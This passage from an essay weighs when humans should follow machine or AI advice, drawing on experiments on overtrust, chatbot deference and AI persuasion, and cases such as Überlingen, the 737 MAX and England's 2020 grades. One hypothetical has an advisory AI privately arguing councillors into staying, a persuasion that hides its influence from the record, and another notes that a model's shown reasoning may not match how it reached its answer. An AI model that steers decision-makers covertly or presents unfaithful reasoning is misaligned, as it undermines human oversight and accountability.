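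Evidence about explanations is less consistent. In the 2024 review, showing people the AI's reasons made no measurable difference, whereas in the 2026 data explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue from other people's studies, not a new experiment, that displayed reasoning can also do harm. The steps a language model shows may not match how it reached its answer, but they look like careful human thought and so encourage people to defer. Explanations could both help and harm if they make people follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong.

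### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

The best-known experiment on trusting a machine in an emergency is now ten years old. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

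Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In extra trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the experimenters told some people that the robot had broken down, and had the robot direct others towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it.

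Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since there was an exit there and a robot built for evacuations might know that the front way was unsafe. The dark room is better evidence of excessive trust, but few people faced it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

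Later work suggests that people trust such robots much less when there is a crowd. In the simulations in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), by Wagner, one of the original researchers, describes another team's test in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance. Wagner also argues that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency, because frightened people behave differently. His group has since turned to virtual reality, partly because volunteers in a staged fire know they are in an experiment, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains.

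Residents below the dam would see their neighbours packing cars, so many might leave whatever a machine told them. The eleven councillors, alone in a room with a screen and no other source of information, are more like the volunteers in the meeting room. Trusting an instruction to stay can also be more dangerous than trusting an instruction to leave. Wagner notes that announcements in the World Trade Center in 2001 told people who were evacuating to go back to their desks.

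### "Cognitive surrender"

More recent experiments have looked at how people use chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a machine a task and still monitoring the result, as people do with a calculator.

Researchers gave 359 people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a confident explanation.

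Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77 per cent compared with 65), although about half of its answers were wrong. In a third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table gives the share of puzzles that participants solved, including those on which they did not consult the chatbot.

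| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80 per cent figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Many would have given its wrong answer anyway, since people working alone solved fewer than half of the puzzles. The first row is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and right advice raised it by about 25.

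On these figures, people would benefit from having the chatbot if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, because 31.5 + 0.36 × 39.5 is roughly 45.8. With payment and feedback, the chatbot would have to be right about 53 per cent of the time, since those participants did better on their own. Participants had good reason to trust a chatbot that would normally get such puzzles right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. But it is worrying that people barely noticed when the advice was wrong.

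Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. A council facing a flood has a strong incentive to get the answer right, but it doesn't find out whether it did until the next morning.

The experiments show that many people will accept a confident wrong answer from AI even when they could have worked out the right one. But they used seven puzzles with known answers, so they cannot show that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation, a claim that Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports in its description of the research for managers.

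### When people follow too readily and when they refuse

Cognitive surrender, like automation bias, involves following a machine too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is an unwillingness to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the resulting errors over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually be right, but in their terms is still not relying on it appropriately, because appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad.

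In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person more easily for the same mistakes. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people followed identical advice on numerical estimates more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. However, experienced professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

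These findings are compatible because people in the first set of experiments had seen the algorithm fail, while most in the second had not. People tend to rely too much on a machine when its errors are hard to see and they have no strong opinion of their own, and too little when they have seen it fail or consider themselves experts. Experience may partly explain why bail judges rejected so many recommendations to detain.

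The fire experiment is an exception, since volunteers had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Urgency may therefore suppress algorithm aversion, though the simulations also differed from the staged fire in other ways. Shaw and Nave's second experiment suggests that haste can instead make wrong advice harder to correct. Participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle and consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72 and 75 per cent). But frequent users who received wrong advice solved only 12 per cent of puzzles under time pressure, compared with 20 per cent without it, partly because people who rejected the chatbot's answer often had no time to find the right one.

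Keeping a person in charge does not by itself prevent over-reliance. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car crash into an object on the road. According to the column, though, airlines have reduced such errors by teaching pilots how automation fails and having them fly by hand from time to time.

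Other attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Almost all the participants were novices, so the results may not apply to pilots or judges. The same council could rely on its AI too much at one meeting and too little at another. Members may ignore the system after a false flood warning, even if its overall record is excellent, or accept whatever it recommends if they have never seen it fail.

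### Better individuals, worse council

Nearly all these experiments tested people one at a time, and a remedy that improves each person's judgement can still make a group's decisions worse. Suppose again that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and each of the eleven councillors 70 per cent. On any night, each councillor has an even chance of adopting the AI's answer without thinking, and otherwise relies on her own judgement. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved much like this, consulting the chatbot about half the time and usually following it.

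Each councillor is now right 77.5 per cent of the time instead of 70. But if their own judgements are independent, the majority's accuracy falls from 92 per cent to 87, because the AI, like a rumour, correlates their errors. The council almost never errs when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, so many councillors repeat its mistake that the majority is right only 15 per cent of the time.

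The result reverses if the council is already following one rumour. The eleven are then right 70 per cent of the time without the AI and 77.5 per cent with it, because some of them now have a second source. As with overriding, whether the advice helps depends on how independent the councillors already were. An independent council could avoid the loss by having members write down their estimates before they see the AI's, then counting the AI's estimate as one of twelve.

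### Helping a group agree

Some researchers have used AI to help a group find its own answer, without recommending one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed issues such as immigration, childcare and the minimum wage. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then simulated an election among the drafts and showed the group the winners. Members criticised the statement they liked best, and the system revised it.

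The experiments involved 5,734 people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, and found them clearer. Groups became less divided after mediation, but groups whose members only shared their opinions did not. The pattern also appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the country's demographics.

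A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were participants the researchers assigned to the role, not professionals. Harvard reports no significant difference between the AI and the human mediators in how well they included the minority's position, although a machine that looks for the most popular statement might be expected to neglect minorities.

The larger problem for the argument about overriding is that a group can agree and still be wrong. If nine of the eleven councillors believe a rumour that the dam wall has cracked, a good mediator will state that belief clearly and fairly. The other two may then accept it, leaving no one on the council who doubts the rumour. Mediation suits disagreements about values, such as how much risk to impose on frail residents, because there may be no independent fact to get right.

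*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of a milder tool, an AI assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages during online arguments about a divisive political issue. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. The assistant therefore helped people hear each other out without pushing them towards a conclusion, but it would correct a false belief only if someone in the conversation already knew it was false.

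In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2026) suggest that a mediator could also supply trustworthy information during the discussion. That would address the problem of shared rumours, but it would also turn the mediator into an adviser whose facts the group has to trust.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

An AI can also argue with people directly. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average relative to a control group who chatted to the AI about something unrelated, and the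 effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated about 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

This result is striking because many psychologists had thought that facts rarely change such beliefs. But most participants still leaned towards believing their theory afterwards. The AI could also draw on years of published evidence about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas on the night of a flood the gauge readings may be the only evidence against a two-hour-old rumour.

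Some experiments suggest that an AI should take sides openly. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* (2025) describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either politically partisan or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their own judgements. The benefit was larger when the assistant's politics opposed theirs.

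The researchers suggest this is because a neutral assistant encourages people to stop thinking, while an obviously biased one gives them something to argue with. Participants underestimated how much the biased assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. Giving people two assistants, with biases on either side of their own views, closed this gap between perceived and actual help.

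A council could copy this by having one AI system argue for evacuating and another for staying. Members would hear the best case for each side and still make the decision themselves. The trials tested individuals judging information, not groups making urgent decisions, so the approach is reasonable to test in a drill but is not yet an established remedy.

### Persuasion works with or without the truth

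AI can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

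The table shows how many points each group of persuaders moved people relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI moved them. For coached debaters, the last column uses only the experiment they took part in.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
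| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. It partly closed the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

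The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds.

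Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The researchers cite separate studies in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and to adopt them.

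The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger, and most people will not give a political chatbot that much attention. Other experts, such as politicians or negotiators, might be more persuasive than debaters. At a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero.

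That decay is reassuring for an election months away, but not for a council that votes within the hour.

### Who decides if the AI can change the vote?

Suppose eight of the eleven councillors want to evacuate and three want to stay. The AI can only advise, and it texts with each of the eight separately to argue against evacuating. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. If each of the eight independently has a 48 per cent chance of changing her mind, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least three will switch and the council will vote to stay. With a human persuader, the chance would be between 30 and 55 per cent.

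Councillors may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers, and they would talk to one another, so this calculation is only an illustration. Its result would be the same whether or not staying is the right choice. If the AI has read the gauges correctly, it has corrected a panicking council without overriding anyone, but if a gauge is stuck, it has persuaded people to stay below a failing dam. The votes and minutes could look the same in both cases, and the councillors would feel equally well informed.

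An advisory system that persuades this well affects accuracy in much the same way as one that can override the council. If everyone ends up agreeing with the AI, the council is right as often as the AI is, so an independent council's accuracy would fall from 92 per cent to 85. Persuasion also hides the AI's influence, because the record shows only a council that chose freely. An override leaves a record of both the council's choice and the AI's, which investigators can compare. After successful persuasion, the councillors become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails.

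One reasonable defence of persuasion is that councillors are always influenced by something, and on this night the alternative to a persuasive AI is a persuasive rumour. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about politics, where much ordinary campaigning is already selective or misleading. The defence depends on whether the AI is more accurate than whatever it displaces. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model and its operators' instructions could matter more than the council's formal right to refuse.

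Unlike an override, persuasion also leaves a member free to change her mind back after hearing from the engineer at the dam. The council can also reduce the AI's influence without giving up its information. Members could record a vote before the AI argues, and treat a large swing afterwards as a reason to pause and check the gauges. They could also limit the AI to short messages, since at human speed and length it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. That would weaken its influence, but those debaters still moved people by almost ten points, and the AI's false claims would be no easier to detect.

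## Four cases in which a machine and a human disagreed

Unlike in an experiment, trusting the wrong adviser in these four cases could lead to deaths or lost university places. The cases are a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, England's school grades in 2020 and a Soviet missile alarm in 1983. None of the machines was AI in the present-day sense. Each followed fixed rules or a formula that people had written in advance, and none could take account of a fact that its designers had left out. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how well a modern system would judge, but they are better evidence of what can go wrong when nobody has properly settled whether the machine or the human has the final say.

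### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. TCAS first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger remains, it issues an advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

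In the last minute, according to the official German inquiry (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), one air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual alert for approaching conflicts, and he did not know the alert was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him.

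Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the two aircraft and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight said the system was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller repeated his order and turned to a third aircraft, so he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

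The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU also concludes that the controller's order, although late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted, since the Boeing would then have stayed level. The accident is therefore weak evidence that TCAS's instructions were better than the controller's.

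The Tupolev crew had some reason to be unsure. Their manual forbade manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement, while international training guidance was to follow the advisory. DW reports that Russian officials later insisted their pilots had to consider both the advisory and air traffic control before deciding for themselves.

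### Why the machine's instruction now prevails

Two months after the collision, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, asked governments in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) to make sure that pilots follow an advisory even when a controller says otherwise. ACAS is ICAO's name for systems such as TCAS. ICAO changed its own procedures the next year. Its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) also cites a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a crew had likewise manoeuvred against an advisory after a conflicting instruction from a controller.

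Under the new text in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about a stall or the ground take priority over the advisory. The advisory overrides the air traffic controller, although the pilot still operates the controls. She also keeps some say in the decision, because another clause preserves her "best judgement and full authority".

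Airlines and regulators accept this rule partly because each crew's safest move depends on what the other crew does. Suppose each crew independently follows its advisory nine times in ten and otherwise flies the opposite way. In 18 per cent of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), exactly one crew disobeys and both aircraft climb or both descend. If each crew obeys 99 times in 100, this falls to 2 per cent. A pilot who trusts her own eyes slightly more than the machine should still obey, because the other crew is relying on her. ICAO warns in its training material that when a crew ignores an advisory, the other aircraft is less well protected than if the disobeying crew's aircraft had no system.

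Pilots could also coordinate by all obeying the controller, but TCAS is faster. Its advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. The controller's radar picture in Zurich refreshed only every 12 seconds, and he could not see that TCAS had issued an advisory. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argues that she has no better basis for making it than TCAS.

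The task is also very narrow. TCAS commands only climbs and descents, and it issues no advisories below about 1,000 feet. It does not decide where the aircraft should go or whose journey matters more.

The rule has not been enough to make pilots obey the machine, even though the reasons for obeying it are unusually good. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In another 58 per cent, pilots did not respond as commanded or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, gives the share who flew the opposite way as 34 per cent. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The full study, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), also found aircraft flying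 every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only.

### Software the pilots did not know about

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing added it because new, larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some rare conditions. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift, and it used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. Pilots could bring the nose back up with a switch, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after they released the switch.

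On 28 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS began to push the nose down, and the two pilots did not understand why, because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, helped them regain control, and they cut power to the motor that was tilting the aircraft.

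The airline kept the aircraft in service. The next morning a different crew faced the same fault without a third pilot to help. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times before he handed control to his first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, poor training and poor maintenance. The Independent quotes them as writing that the absence of MCAS from manuals and training made it hard for crews to diagnose the problem. The faulty sensor was second-hand, and nobody had tested it properly before fitting it.

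Boeing had relied on pilots as the safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that the company followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. They could have switched off the motor at any time, as the previous crew had done. But a human override works only if people can tell what to override, and these pilots were facing several alarms at once and had never heard of MCAS.

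A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew cut the power to the motor, as Boeing advised, but could not bring the nose up by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling pilots about the software was not enough, because the method for overruling it was too hard to use at the speed they were flying.

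Some of the responsibility may lie with the crews. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, the pilot James Albright (2019) accepts the criticism of Boeing and the regulator but worries that it obscures the need for better training. American and French accident investigators later argued that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how its crew had flown. Either better training or a second sensor might have saved both aircraft. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree, although the comparison cannot show which one is wrong. It pushes only once each time both sensors signal danger, and never harder than the pilots can counter.

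### A formula for school grades

England's 2020 grades are the clearest example here of a collective decision, because officials were deciding for hundreds of thousands of students. The government cancelled that summer's exams, including the A levels that largely determine university places, because of Covid-19. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject.

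Teachers tend to predict grades generously. The economist Gill Wyness found in 2016 that 75 per cent of university applicants had been predicted better results than they achieved. In 2020, teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* (the highest) from about 25 per cent to about 38. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, wanted grades to mean the same across schools and years. It told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that a statistical model would make their judgements consistent.

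The model is called the "direct centre-level performance approach" in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In larger classes it ignored the teachers' grades and kept only their ranking. For each grade, it calculated the share of the class that should receive it:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years. The rest of the formula adjusts for whether this year's class is stronger than past ones. The term q is the share of this year's class that would be expected to get the grade, based on national patterns and the students' earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the school's past classes. The term r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results are on record.

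For example, a school might have a class of 20 in a subject where 10 per cent of its past students got an A. If this year's students have stronger earlier results, so that q is 20 per cent and p is 15 per cent, and r is 0.8, the share of As is 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 15) = 14 per cent, or about three students. If the teachers had submitted six As, the students ranked fourth, fifth and sixth would move down to a B, whatever the quality of their own work. Ofqual then made a further adjustment to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

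The formula needs enough students for past percentages to be reliable. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, and combined them with the formula's results for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but it left the teachers' optimism uncorrected in small classes, which are more common in private schools. Compared with 2019, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2.0 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

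When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3 per cent of all grades were two lower and 0.2 per cent were three lower. The model most disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak past results. If nobody at a school had recently achieved an A* in a subject, and that year's class looked no stronger on paper, even an exceptional student would struggle to get one. The model cut the share of grades at C or above by about 10 percentage points among the poorest third or so of students, compared with about 8 among the richest. That gap may be partly because teachers had been more generous to poorer students.

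It is hard to say whether the model was more accurate than the teachers. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, it predicted roughly six in ten grades exactly in many larger A-level subjects, and most of the others to within one grade. But teachers had not ranked students in 2019, so the test used rankings from the actual exam results, which made the task easier. In 2020 there were no exam results to compare with either set of grades. The bail studies did have outcomes, though only for defendants whom judges released.

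The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual had designed it to do. But correcting an average does little to identify which students the teachers had overrated. If teachers give six students in a class an A and that is three too many, the formula downgrades the three ranked lowest of the six, one of whom may have deserved an A more than someone ranked above her.

Students had few ways to object. Ofqual's guidance for families, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), answered questions about appeals, but a student could not directly challenge her grade by arguing that her work was better than the formula implied. Schools could appeal on limited grounds, such as wrong data. Two days before the results, the government promised that students could also use their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same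 day.

On 17 August, after protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This repaired most of the grades, but some harm remained because some universities had already filled their places. It also restored the generous grading that Ofqual had tried to correct, which put students whose teachers had graded strictly at a disadvantage.

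### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

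Petrov's account rests mostly on interviews he gave years later, including one with David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 and one with the BBC in 2013, and no public inquiry report exists to check it against. He gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. The alarm had passed through nearly thirty levels of checks suspiciously quickly, and colleagues watching by other means had seen no missiles. He also spoke of a gut feeling, and said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

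Petrov's decision was only partly instinct, since he could list most of his reasons. He resisted automation bias by using facts the computer left out, especially how a nuclear war would probably begin. Without those facts, an officer with the same feeling would have had much less reason to trust it.

One correct judgement is also weak evidence of a person's reliability. Suppose we think it equally likely that an officer is right in 90 per cent of such alarms or in only 50 per cent. After seeing him get one right, we should raise the chance that he is the more reliable kind from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent, which is not enough to trust him with a civilisation's survival.

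The record of other alarms does not help much. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack has so far been false, so we have no case of a person correctly recognising a real one. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right each time, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack.

Petrov's best-known reason would have led to the wrong conclusion in an earlier false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. An officer who expected a real strike to be large would have found this convincing. NORAD staff instead checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. This is better evidence for checking a second source than for trusting instinct.

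It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that nobody would have ordered a launch on the evidence of a single system, though the mission had an interest in saying so. If it was right, other checks could still have exposed the false alarm before anyone acted on it; otherwise, the Soviet Union was relying on the temperament of whoever was on duty.

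### Why the machine gained power in only one case

The authorities gave machines more power after Überlingen and less after the 737 MAX crashes and the grades case. The table compares the conditions.

| Condition | Überlingen | 737 MAX | England's grades | Soviet alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 35 seconds | Seconds for each push, minutes in all | About five months | Minutes |
| Feedback on errors | Frequent advisories, with radar records | Pilots felt the push but did not know its cause | No exam results to compare | No real attack to learn from |
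| Agreed standard of correctness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure | Crews knew the system, but the rules conflicted | None before the first crash | Outline beforehand, full method on results day | The officer knew the system's weaknesses |
| Appeal | No time | A cut-off switch, if crews knew to use it | Through schools, on limited grounds | Superiors and other sensors could check |
| Reversibility | None after impact | Each push was reversible at first | Grades yes, university places only partly | None after a launch |

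TCAS and MCAS both had only seconds to act, so speed, the usual argument for letting a machine decide, doesn't distinguish them. TCAS announces its command aloud to crews who have trained for it and compares its own readings with those of the other aircraft, while MCAS acted silently on one reading. When people won't have time to check a machine, its designers have to check it in advance, and Boeing did not check MCAS enough.

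The council below the dam has several hours, so it can telephone an engineer or send someone to look at the wall before deciding whether to follow the machine. Residents need a single plan, or they may block the bridge for one another, but a clear order from the council would provide one just as well as an order from an AI. The stronger parallel with aviation is the risk of a stuck gauge, which the town could reduce by installing a second gauge.

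Feedback lets people find a machine's faults before the next emergency. Engineers can replay real encounters and improve TCAS. Before Überlingen, they had already developed a change that, according to Eurocontrol's simulation, would have reversed the commands in time to prevent the collision if the Boeing crew had obeyed the new command. A town may never see its dam fail, so its position is more like Petrov's, with little feedback to learn from.

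Everyone agrees that two aircraft should not collide, but people disagreed about what a correct grade was. Ofqual wanted an A in 2020 to be worth as much as an A in 2019, while many students wanted a grade that reflected their own work. A better formula would have produced fewer bad individual results, but people would still have had to decide which aim should come first. The same is true of an evacuation if people disagree about how much danger to impose on frail residents.

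Appeals and reversals are most useful when there is time for them, so the handling of the grades is harder to excuse. Ofqual had months, but students saw their grades only when universities were about to allocate places. Showing schools provisional grades in July and asking them to justify unusual ones might have caught some of the worst cases without giving up all control over grade inflation. In a flood, a mistaken order to leave is easier to correct than a mistaken order to stay, because residents who leave can come home if the dam holds, but those who stay cannot undo the decision if it fails.

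### What famous cases cannot show

The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition. They also cannot show how often overriding helps, because people remember disasters and narrow escapes, and a collision that TCAS prevents leaves no accident to investigate.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a machine and a human disagree a thousand times, and the machine is right 950 times. If half of its 50 mistakes become public but only one in a hundred of its successes does, the public will know of 25 failures and about 10 successes. The machine would then be wrong in about 72 per cent of the publicly known cases, although it was right in 95 per cent of all cases. Petrov's fame may distort the picture further, because a person who is right to ignore a computer makes a better story than one who is right to follow it.

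ICAO's 2002 letter cites monitoring programmes in which collision-avoidance systems contributed to safety in many real events, but it doesn't count successes and failures. Measuring the success rate would require a record of every disagreement between human and machine, including those with little consequence. Bail courts keep records that come close to this. Eurocontrol's radar recordings show how often pilots obeyed an advisory, but not how many of the aircraft would have collided if the pilots had done the opposite.

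## Whether judging better gives a right to decide for others

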